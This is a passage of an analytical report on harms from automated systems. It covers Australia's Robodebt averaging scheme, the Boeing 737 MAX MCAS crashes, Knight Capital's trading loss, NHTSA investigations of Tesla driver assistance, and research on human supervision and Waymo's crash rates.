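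The same arithmetic gives the right answer for anyone who earned the same amount every fortnight. It would also have worked here if the employer had given exact dates, since A$26,000 over 13 fortnights is A$2,000 a fortnight, with nothing assigned to the months without work. But employers could give the whole financial year as the period of employment.

The software also sometimes deleted earnings that people had already declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. Averaging was the bigger problem. By 27 January 2017, DHS had used it to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

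### The money and the deaths

The best recent figures come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved a new settlement in June 2026. The government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Information Age (2023) reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, but that figure may include people whose debts DHS calculated from their own pay records. The court did not count those debts as Robodebts.

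The government promised refunds in 2020, but by then people had taken out loans, used credit cards or drawn down their retirement savings to pay the debts. Information Age also reports that the debts contributed to the suicides of two young men, and that the royal commission was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind". Beach, the judge in the 2026 case, referred to many documented deaths connected to the debts. The new settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after losing someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.

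The first settlement, in 2021, provided about A$112 million. The second adds A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. *The New Daily's Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved (2026)* reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the compensation. That averages A$3,800 each before deducting the A$35 million that goes to the company that helped fund the case. Claimants who repaid a debt based wholly on averaging can choose a fixed A$1,750 without proving any further loss. Those who choose an individual assessment can receive more, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness, but in October 2026 Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gave mid-2028 as the expected start of those payments.

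The New Daily puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the A$1.7 billion it had hoped to save.

### The case for blaming institutions

Officials had good reason to know that averaging was wrong before the first letter went out. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. Policy staff warned that the resulting debts might be incorrect. The document that Morrison signed in February 2015 noted that the scheme would need new legislation. By early March, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change.

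The pilot's results were another warning. The commission concluded that, if they held at full scale, 60 percent of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate (Self Employed Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*). In January 2017, an employee alleged that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided.

Outside checks did little to stop the scheme. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. DHS complied in those individual cases but kept using averaging for everyone else. A law firm's draft advice in August 2018 concluded that the method was unlawful, but nobody finalized or acted on it. The government stopped raising debts on averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had reached much the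 same conclusion and a recipient, Deanna Amato, had brought a test case.

In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reported that two of the six people investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled social services officials in 2015, and the other had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, in 2017. The other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The royal commission had criticized Morrison for taking the proposal to Cabinet without asking why the legal advice had apparently reversed. But SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption investigators attributed his failure to spot the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments.

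Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, concludes from this history in *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) that "automation as such has not been the issue". He blames failures of governance, design, ethics and law. Australia's welfare agency had used computers for decades, and they had helped prevent serious errors as it lost experienced staff. He adds that the government failed to appeal more than 200 adverse tribunal rulings, which kept the problem out of public view.

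This argument is strong because the harm didn't depend on a computational mistake. Dividing A$26,000 by 26 without error would still have led to a A$6,400 bill for the person in the example. The harm also didn't depend entirely on automation, since employees provide little protection against a bad rule they have to follow. In 2015, DHS ran a manual version of the program in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the annual figure when a recipient didn't respond.

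However, the royal commission also concluded that removing the human element "was a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The scale of the scheme supports this. The planned 866,857 reviews would have taken about 43 years at the old rate of 20,000 a year, but DHS could start them all in about 43 weeks by sending 20,000 letters a week. The department could have hired more people instead, but that would have reduced the savings that justified the scheme. Officials chose the rule and ignored the warnings, but automation let them apply it to hundreds of thousands of people before the government abandoned it in 2019.

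Illegality is also only part of the explanation. It is why the government had to give the money back. But if Parliament had changed the law to permit averaging, the person in the example would still have had to repay money they had needed while out of work, and the demand would have been just as hard to pay.

### Would a more capable system have done less harm?

Better software would have prevented some of the errors, such as losing earnings that people had declared or counting the same job twice. But no software, however intelligent, could work out 26 fortnightly amounts from one annual total. A$26,000 could be A$1,000 every fortnight, A$2,000 in half of them, or a single payment for a month's work.

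A machine-learning model might guess better than a flat average. It could learn that people in seasonal jobs tend to have long gaps between paychecks, and adjust for that. Suppose such a model had cut the share of reviews producing a wrong debt from the pilot's 60 percent to a hypothetical 10 percent. Across 866,857 reviews, it would still have produced about 87,000 wrong debts, compared with 520,000 from simple averaging. DHS would have prevented even more wrong debts by using the simple rule on only 20,000 files, which would have produced 12,000.

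The most useful change would have required very little capability. DHS could have programmed the system to raise a debt only when it had pay records for the fortnights in question, and to send every other case to an officer. The department had done roughly this before 2015, with less automation.

A smarter system might have been worse. Information Age reports the royal commission's warning that "more sophisticated AI and automation" could have even more disastrous effects, because it is harder to understand how complex systems go wrong. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* makes a similar point about AI systems whose reasoning the people affected may never understand. Averaging was simple enough that a tribunal member could see why it didn't prove a debt. Even so, the debt notices didn't explain the calculation, and it took years of hearings and lawsuits to bring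 out the details. A neural network that made fewer errors, but ones nobody could explain, might plausibly have lasted longer, though Robodebt can't provide evidence for this.

### Michigan and the Netherlands

MiDAS, the Michigan fraud-detection system mentioned earlier, was more elaborate than Robodebt. From 2013, it searched unemployment claims for discrepancies and could issue fraud findings without any human decision. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread earnings evenly over weeks in which people hadn't earned them. The state later reviewed 22,427 of the automated fraud findings and overturned 93 percent. A fuller review found that 85 percent of the fully automated findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those with some staff involvement.

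This is some of the most direct evidence that human involvement can reduce errors in this kind of work. But it didn't come from an experiment, and the cases that reached staff may have differed from the others. Staff also got nearly half of their cases wrong, so their involvement alone was a poor safeguard.

The Dutch tax authority used a more sophisticated method, a machine-learning model that from 2013 scored childcare benefit applications by their risk of being incorrect. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials received the riskiest applications without being told why the model had selected them. The authority could stop a family's payments and demand a full year's benefit back over a small mistake. The affair harmed tens of thousands of parents, led the government to resign in January 2021 and resulted in compensation costing billions of euros.

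The Dutch model learned from data and had a human check that Robodebt lacked, yet it was part of a comparably serious disaster. It is unclear how much of the damage the model caused. Many parents got into trouble through investigations of childcare agencies, and the harsh repayment rules would have hurt families however officials had picked them. The case therefore doesn't prove that greater sophistication made things worse, but it does show that a learning model and a human reviewer are not enough to make a system safe when the agency using it can ruin a family over a paperwork error.

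### Whether Robodebt was AI

People wrote Robodebt's rules by hand, and it didn't learn from data. Raymond Sun, a technology lawyer quoted by IDM, therefore regards it as "not technically an AI system". Carney treats automated decision-making as a subset of AI, so Robodebt would count as AI. An Australian Senate committee avoids the question in the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, which covers any use of computers to automate all or part of an administrative decision, and this clearly includes Robodebt.

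Robodebt shows that low capability doesn't make an automated system safe, although on a narrow definition of AI it isn't evidence about AI. The definition also matters for regulation. The EU's AI Act treats AI that assesses people's eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, but a law of that kind may not cover a hand-written averaging rule that does the same job.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) framed its recommendations around automation. It asked the government to consider a single legal framework that would let people seek review of automated decisions, have departments explain in plain language how they make those decisions, and let independent experts inspect the rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to audit the systems for fairness and technical soundness. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that the reforms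 since then better protect individual rights but do little about the structural reasons governments build such systems.

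## Simple automation with power to act: the Boeing 737 MAX and Knight Capital

Robodebt did its damage by mail over several years, which gave tribunals and lawyers time to find the fault. Two other simple programs gave people only minutes or seconds to respond. One was a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The other was a stock-trading program at the American broker Knight Capital, which lost the firm more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of unintended trading. Both programs followed fixed rules and had almost no intelligence, but they could act without anyone's approval.

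### What MCAS did

In 2011, facing competition from a new, more fuel-efficient Airbus A320, Boeing decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new plane. The 737 sits low to the ground, so engineers had to mount the new engines higher and farther forward. This changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If that angle gets too high, the wing loses lift and the plane stalls.

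Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a small movable wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps up.

The fullest public account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The staff judge Boeing harshly, but they draw heavily on the company's emails and the official accident investigations.

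### How one faulty sensor could bring down a plane

Each 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. MCAS used only one of them at a time, alternating between flights. A single fault could therefore start this sequence:

1. The sensor in use shows a dangerously high angle although the plane is climbing normally.
2. The pilots retract the flaps after takeoff, and MCAS pushes the nose down.
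3. The pilots pull back on the control column and adjust the stabilizer to bring the nose up.
4. MCAS resets. The sensor still shows a high angle, so MCAS pushes the nose down again.
5. The cycle continues until the pilots cut electric power to the stabilizer or lose control.

In simulator tests, Indonesian investigators found that the control column became too heavy to move after the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system had activated only twice without a response from the pilot.

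On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia went through this sequence and survived. A mechanic had just installed a refurbished sensor, which was miscalibrated, according to The Phnom Penh Post. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognized what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabilizer. The captain later reported several warnings to maintenance staff but didn't mention the switches.

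The next day, a different crew flew the same plane as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings soon after takeoff. MCAS activated four times, and the plane crashed within about six minutes, killing all 157 people on board.

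Poor maintenance contributed to the Lion Air crash. Inexperience is a weaker explanation, since both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. The earlier Lion Air flight suggests that a crew could handle the fault if somebody understood it quickly enough, although that crew had an extra pilot who wasn't flying the plane.

### More authority without a new safety assessment

In Boeing's original design, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. It activated only at higher speeds, and only when both the angle of attack and the G-force were above set limits. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled poorly near low-speed stalls, Boeing's managers approved a version that could also activate at low speeds and move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far.

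Boeing didn't then reassess what would happen if a part failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the change, told the committee's staff that he hadn't known that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

Other engineers had seen the danger. One asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, an engineer asked by email what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which was wrong. Participants in a meeting that month considered false readings and concluded that no redesign was necessary.

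Boeing's safety case relied on the assumption that pilots would treat a false activation like a runaway stabilizer, a fault they already trained for, and respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one Boeing pilot responded in about four seconds with help from a colleague. Another took more than 10 seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing recorded the danger of a slow response in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but told the committee it could find no record of sharing them with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

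The four-second assumption was also too optimistic because a faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, a stall warning, and false airspeed and altitude readings at the same time. US accident investigators found that Boeing hadn't tested how pilots would respond to all of these at once. Boeing could let MCAS rely on one sensor because it didn't rate a false activation as dangerous enough to require backup parts.

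Boeing denies hiding the system. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly described MCAS to regulators, including its extension to low speeds, and that FAA staff had seen the new version in test flights. An international panel of aviation authorities agreed that the FAA knew about MCAS, but found the information so fragmented that its implications were hard to recognize.

### What Boeing told pilots

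Most pilots had never heard of MCAS before the first crash. On 30 March 2016, Boeing managers approved the more powerful version, and a few hours later the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. A Boeing pilot assured the agency that the system operated only far outside normal flight conditions. The FAA officials who agreed to the removal didn't know about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

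Boeing had a commercial reason to keep attention away from MCAS. It wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots to the MAX without simulator sessions, and employees had noted in 2013 that emphasizing MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training.

Boeing had also included an alert to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but a software mistake kept it from working on more than 80 percent of MAX planes. Boeing found the problem in 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. It maintained that the alert wasn't necessary for safety, but a working alert on the first Lion Air flight might have led mechanics to the bad sensor.

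### How Boeing made MCAS safer

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash. When it let the plane return to service, the FAA (2020) listed MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its authority as the first three safety issues. Boeing's *737 Updates* describes a change for each. MCAS now compares both sensors before it activates, activates only once, and never moves the stabilizer further than a pilot can counter with the control column alone. The FAA also required an alert for when the sensors disagree, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*.

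Boeing had already used similar limits in the version of MCAS it put on the KC-46, a refueling tanker for the US Air Force.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes | 737 MAX after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors used at a time | At least two | One | Two |
| Movements | One per activation | Repeated | One activation |
| Authority over the stabilizer | Small | Up to 2.5 degrees per activation | Never more than the control column can counter |
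| What a pilot must do to overcome it | Pull back on the column | Recognize the fault and cut power to the stabilizer | Pull back on the column |

The redesigned software is barely more capable than the old version, since comparing two sensor readings takes very little intelligence. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* also points out how little Boeing needed to change to make a false activation harmless. If the sensors disagree, the computer turns MCAS off, and the plane can fly without it.

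MCAS also has about as much autonomy as before, in that it still acts without asking the pilot. Boeing reduced the danger mainly by limiting what the software could do with bad information. The tanker is weaker evidence, because military crews fly it in different conditions, but it shows that Boeing knew how to build those limits.

### Old code on one of Knight's servers

Knight Capital handled about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the failure to a function called Power Peg.

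Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. A counter had tracked how many shares Power Peg traded and stopped it from sending more orders once it had filled the customer's request. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to a different part of the software without retesting Power Peg, so nobody noticed that it would no longer stop sending orders.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program aimed at small investors. The new code reused the on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

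The program started on 1 August. If a customer wanted to buy 1,000 shares, seven of the servers would buy them in small batches and stop. On the eighth, the setting turned on Power Peg, which would buy the 1,000 shares and then keep sending orders for more.

Knight's faulty software received 212 customer orders but made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and a $3.15 billion bet against the shares of 74 others. Getting rid of these positions cost it more than $460 million. The trading also moved prices for other people. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10 percent while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

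### The warnings at Knight

Knight had almost an hour and a half to prevent this before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them when they arrived.

Soon after the market opened, senior employees saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that would stop the trading. Its monitoring screen didn't show the limits, so employees had to know them already, and its figures updated slowly when trading was heavy.

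The technology team then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused Power Peg to run on those servers too. Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode. Knight also lacked a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Neither safeguard would have required more intelligent software. The firm had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a system used test data in live trading, but it fixed that problem without reviewing its wider controls.

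Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

### What "autonomy" leaves out

Both MCAS and Knight's router acted without a person approving each action, so they had substantial autonomy. But several other things affected how much harm they could do.

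Boeing gave MCAS more authority by letting it move the stabilizer four times as far. MCAS already acted without human approval, but the change made each mistake harder to correct. In the harm formula, more authority usually raises s, and it can also lower c if people have to overcome a more powerful action in time.

Speed affects c too. If an employee at Knight had needed to approve every trade with a click, and could manage one a second, the firm would have made at most 2,700 trades in 45 minutes instead of 4 million. If losses had risen in proportion to trades, it would have lost about $310,000. This is an argument for human approval, though a broker that handles a tenth of the market couldn't operate that way. An automatic spending limit would have preserved most of the speed and stopped the trading much sooner.

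Repetition can turn a manageable error into a disaster. At Knight, sending one duplicate order would have been a minor mistake. On the 737 MAX, the original version of MCAS repeated an unwanted movement after pilots had corrected it. Boeing's test pilots and engineers had discussed repeated activations, but they made a serious error in judging them no worse than a single one.

Reversibility concerns whether people can undo an action and how long they have to do it. The pilots could move the stabilizer back, but only while they still had enough control and altitude to recover. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, but at a loss. An action can be reversible at first and permanent, or very expensive to undo, a few minutes later.

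Human oversight works only if people can notice a problem, understand it and stop it before it causes serious harm. A pilot who takes 10 seconds to respond provides little protection if the plane becomes unrecoverable sooner. Having someone in charge doesn't guarantee this. Human supervisors of driver assistance are sometimes inattentive, but the 737 MAX pilots were paying attention and fought MCAS until the end. Knight's staff tried to fix the router, but they misunderstood the fault and made the problem worse.

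These cases partly support the view of Mitchell and colleagues that risk rises as people hand over control. The stronger version of MCAS is a good example if "control" includes authority. But the cases don't support ranking systems only by how rarely they ask for permission. All three versions of MCAS in the table would rank roughly the same on that measure, although the one Boeing first sold on the MAX was much more dangerous than the other two.

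### Whether these cases are evidence about AI

Many definitions of AI would exclude both systems. MCAS followed a fixed rule about sensor readings, and Power Peg was ordinary code with a missing check. Neither case is evidence about machine learning or about how a highly capable system would behave with the same authority. A more capable flight computer might have detected that the sensor reading was implausible, but it might also have made unfamiliar mistakes that were harder for pilots to diagnose.

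The claim that harm rises with autonomy doesn't depend on a system being intelligent. If the claim is about systems that act without approval, simple automation is a fair test of it. In one respect it is a cleaner test, because the software in the 737 MAX and at Knight Capital was too basic for superior planning or deception to explain either disaster. Authority, speed and repetition were enough to cause great harm. These features also matter for AI agents that act quickly on computer systems, although the two cases don't show how often such agents will fail.

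### The safety record of automated planes

A stronger objection is that these disasters were picked from fields where automation has mostly been useful. Air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, as airliners have become much more automated. The SEC acknowledges that automated trading has given investors faster execution and lowered some of their costs.

This is strong evidence against the idea that more automation must mean more harm per use. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from automation, because engines, navigation, pilot training and accident investigation improved over the same period. But if automation had greatly increased the danger overall, these other changes would have had to far outweigh it.

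The 737 MAX was a large exception to the trend. The fleet had made roughly half a million flights before the grounding, so its two fatal crashes were about four per million flights, while the usual rate for airliners at the time was well below one per million. Two crashes are too few for a precise estimate, but investigators found the same software fault behind both, so bad luck is a poor explanation for the high rate.

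Aviation's good record also comes from regulated automation. Under general FAA guidance, the failure of a single part should never cause a catastrophe, however simple or sophisticated the system. Applying that principle to MCAS would have required a second sensor or much less authority. The principle failed to protect passengers because Boeing assumed that pilots would correct a false activation in time, and regulators approved the plane without properly testing that assumption.

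## Driver assistance and driverless cars compared

Boeing assumed that trained pilots would correct an MCAS fault within four seconds. Carmakers assume something similar about ordinary drivers, because most of the automation they sell needs a person to watch it constantly. Some taxis, however, now drive with nobody at the wheel. Cars are one of the few technologies in which systems with very different amounts of autonomy do roughly the same job and regulators collect crash reports.

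These reports count against the idea that harm per use rises steadily with autonomy. Researchers have found no convincing evidence that driver assistance prevents crashes, while Waymo's driverless taxis crash about a third as often per mile as human drivers. But nobody has compared the two kinds of system directly, and they differ in much more than autonomy.

### The levels of driving automation

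SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (fully self-driving). At Level 1, the car helps with one task, such as keeping a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, explains the higher levels in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

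At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must stay alert and be ready to take over at any time. General Motors' Super Cruise, Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot are Level 2 systems. At Level 3, the car can drive without constant supervision in certain conditions, but someone must sit in the driver's seat and take over on request. Very few cars have Level 3 systems. At Level 4, the car does all the driving within set limits, such as a particular city or type of weather, and needs no supervisor. Waymo's taxis are at Level 4. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere, but none exists yet.

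The levels measure autonomy, not capability. A slow shuttle that follows one fixed route with no driver would be Level 4. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can handle city traffic but is only Level 2, because Tesla requires the driver to supervise it. Going from Level 2 to Level 4 removes most of the human contribution to c, the chance in the harm formula that someone catches an error in time.

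### The Autopilot investigation

Autopilot combines cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating it after a series of crashes involving emergency responders. NHTSA closed its main investigation, EA22002, in April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use.

NHTSA set aside 489 of these and kept 467, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). A more detailed document, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), gives the breakdown:

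| NHTSA's finding | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver apparently turned off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
| **Kept for analysis** | **467** | **13** |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
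| The car was using a test version of FSD | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| **Set aside** | **489** | **16** |

NHTSA concluded that foreseeable misuse by drivers, mostly inattention, played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them, and at least ten in 19 of those. In 82 percent of the 135 crashes where investigators checked the driver's response, the driver didn't brake at all or braked less than a second before impact.

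These drivers had satisfied Tesla's own checks on their attention. NHTSA blamed Autopilot's design, which took a lot of control over the car but did little to keep the driver involved. If a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autosteer resisted and then turned itself off, whereas competing systems paused and came back on. The name "Autopilot" also suggested that the driver wasn't in control. NHTSA said this led to a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

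This is a clear case of what CSET's researchers call a failure of human oversight. It is good evidence of how supervision fails, but it can't show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. NHTSA didn't know the true crash rate, partly because Tesla mostly receives automatic crash data only when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in 18 percent of the crashes US police record. Crash records also leave out the times when Autopilot kept a car in its lane while a tired driver would have drifted.

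In December 2023, Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot and sent out software with stronger warnings. NHTSA opened a new inquiry four months later, after 20 further crashes in cars with the new software (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The Associated Press (2024) reported that investigators also couldn't find a difference between the warnings before and after the recall.

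### Investigations of Tesla's newer systems

FSD can do much more than Autopilot, but it remains at Level 2. Two later NHTSA investigations suggest that the kind of problem the agency found in Autopilot has not faded, and that greater capability is not enough to make supervised driving safe.

NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries. Most involved cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. At least some of the cars stopped completely at a red light and then drove into the intersection. A driver who has just seen the car stop correctly has little reason to expect this, and NHTSA is investigating whether such sudden maneuvers leave drivers enough time to intervene.

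The other investigation concerns poor visibility. Tesla began removing radar from its driver assistance in 2021 and now relies only on cameras, which glare, fog or dust can impair. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. FSD either failed to detect the poor conditions or didn't alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla estimated that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. The agency widened the investigation from 2.4 million cars to 3.2 million in March 2026, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. In a letter to Tesla that July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA wrote that the drivers may not have known they needed to intervene, and asked for the background to an internal Tesla document titled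 "Radar Saves Us".

A crash in a Tesla with Full Self-Driving (FSD) isn't necessarily FSD's fault. Since 2016, NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes that may have involved driver assistance (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026). But in one recent case, investigators found that the driver had overridden the system (Campbell, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, 2026).

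Tesla publishes some crash and mileage figures for FSD, and says they show far fewer major collisions than human drivers have. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, objects that FSD crashes have recently grown faster than FSD miles. But the share of those miles driven off highways also rose, from 36 to 42 percent, and city driving is harder, so a higher crash rate doesn't necessarily mean the software got worse. US Senator Markey's office warns that Tesla's data may undercount some of the most serious crashes. I wouldn't put much weight on either side's figures until someone outside the company can check them.

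Tesla has also started a driverless service. Its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit into how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) gave a count of eight crashes after about two months, which can't be converted into a rate without the mileage.

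### Does driver assistance prevent crashes?

The best test so far compares cars of the same model with and without partial automation (Level 2). Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, studied Nissan Rogues from model years 2017–19 and BMW cars from 2013–17, using police crash records from 17 US states and mileage estimates based on odometer readings. The study focused on highways, where drivers are most likely to use the system, and on the kinds of crash it could plausibly prevent.

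Nissans with partial automation ran into the vehicle ahead less often than those with only emergency braking, but something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible. The reduction was 26 percent on highways and 43 percent on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, where drivers would seldom use the system. Better headlights are one possible explanation, because the cars with partial automation also drifted out of their lanes less often, and that difference was largest in the dark. Among the BMWs, partial automation was associated with 11 percent fewer lane-departure crashes, but the true effect could have been anywhere from a 32 percent reduction to a 17 percent increase.

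Cicchino found "no convincing evidence" that partial automation prevents crashes. An earlier analysis of insurance claims for the same vehicles also found no clear additional benefit (IIHS, 2024). This isn't evidence that partial automation causes crashes. The researchers didn't know when drivers had the system switched on, and if drivers rarely used it, any benefit or danger would be hard to detect. The systems were also early designs, and newer ones could be better.

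Emergency braking did much better, cutting the Rogue's rear-end crashes on highways by about half. It acts automatically, but only when the driver seems to have missed something. Partial automation reverses these roles. The car does the routine driving and the person has to notice its mistakes, which people are much worse at than they tend to expect.

### Why people are poor supervisors

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and other automated processes. Designers automate work because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that designers don't know how to automate. The operator has to monitor a process that almost never fails, which people do badly after about half an hour. When it does fail, the operator must take over in unusual conditions with skills that have weakened from lack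 of practice. Better automation makes this worse because failures become rarer, so the operator gets less practice.

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey tested this idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that varied how much of a task the automation took over. As automation increased, people and machines together performed better in normal operation, and the people's workload tended to fall. But people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. Both problems were most likely once automation moved from helping people interpret information to choosing actions for them. The analysis summarized the effects by statistical significance, so it is better evidence of their direction than of their size. The experiments also used tasks such as supervising simulated industrial systems, so the results may not reflect what happens over months of driving.

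IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found something similar on real roads when they lent a Volvo with a Level 2 system to each of 10 drivers for a month. By the end, the drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These are the corrected figures from IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), issued after researchers found errors in how they had coded the video.

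Attention reminders had limited effect. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month, having never used partial automation before. They triggered 3,858 warnings over about 12,000 miles on Autopilot, or roughly one every three miles. From the first week to the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 percent, but the rate at which they escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64 percent. Drivers had learned to nudge the wheel before the warnings escalated, and some went straight back to what they had been doing. In a separate study of 29 Volvo drivers, one group was doing something else, such as eating or using a phone, for more than 30 percent of the time the system was on.

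These studies are small and measured attention, not crashes, but they make it plausible that a moderate amount of automation could be the most dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crude system makes 1,000 dangerous errors per million miles and its wary driver misses 0.1 percent of them, which leads to one crash. A better system makes only 100 errors, but its bored driver misses 3 percent of them, which leads to three crashes. A driverless system that makes one error per million miles, with nobody to catch it, would have one crash.

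Removing the driver from the better system would not make it safer, because no one would catch any of its 100 errors. A driverless car has to be good enough to make up for losing even a distracted driver.

### Waymo's crash record

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) offer the strongest independent evidence that one company's cars are that good. They started with the crash reports that US law requires from operators of Level 4 cars. These include events that few people would report, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. They then removed duplicates, crashes on private property and cases where the automation was off, which left 736 crashes from mid-2021 to the end of 2024.

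The researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted 159 crashes that qualified or might have, 64 of which involved Waymo cars operating without a driver. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver, so they had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities and years had 4.06 per million miles, excluding freeways, which Waymo didn't yet use without a driver. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower.

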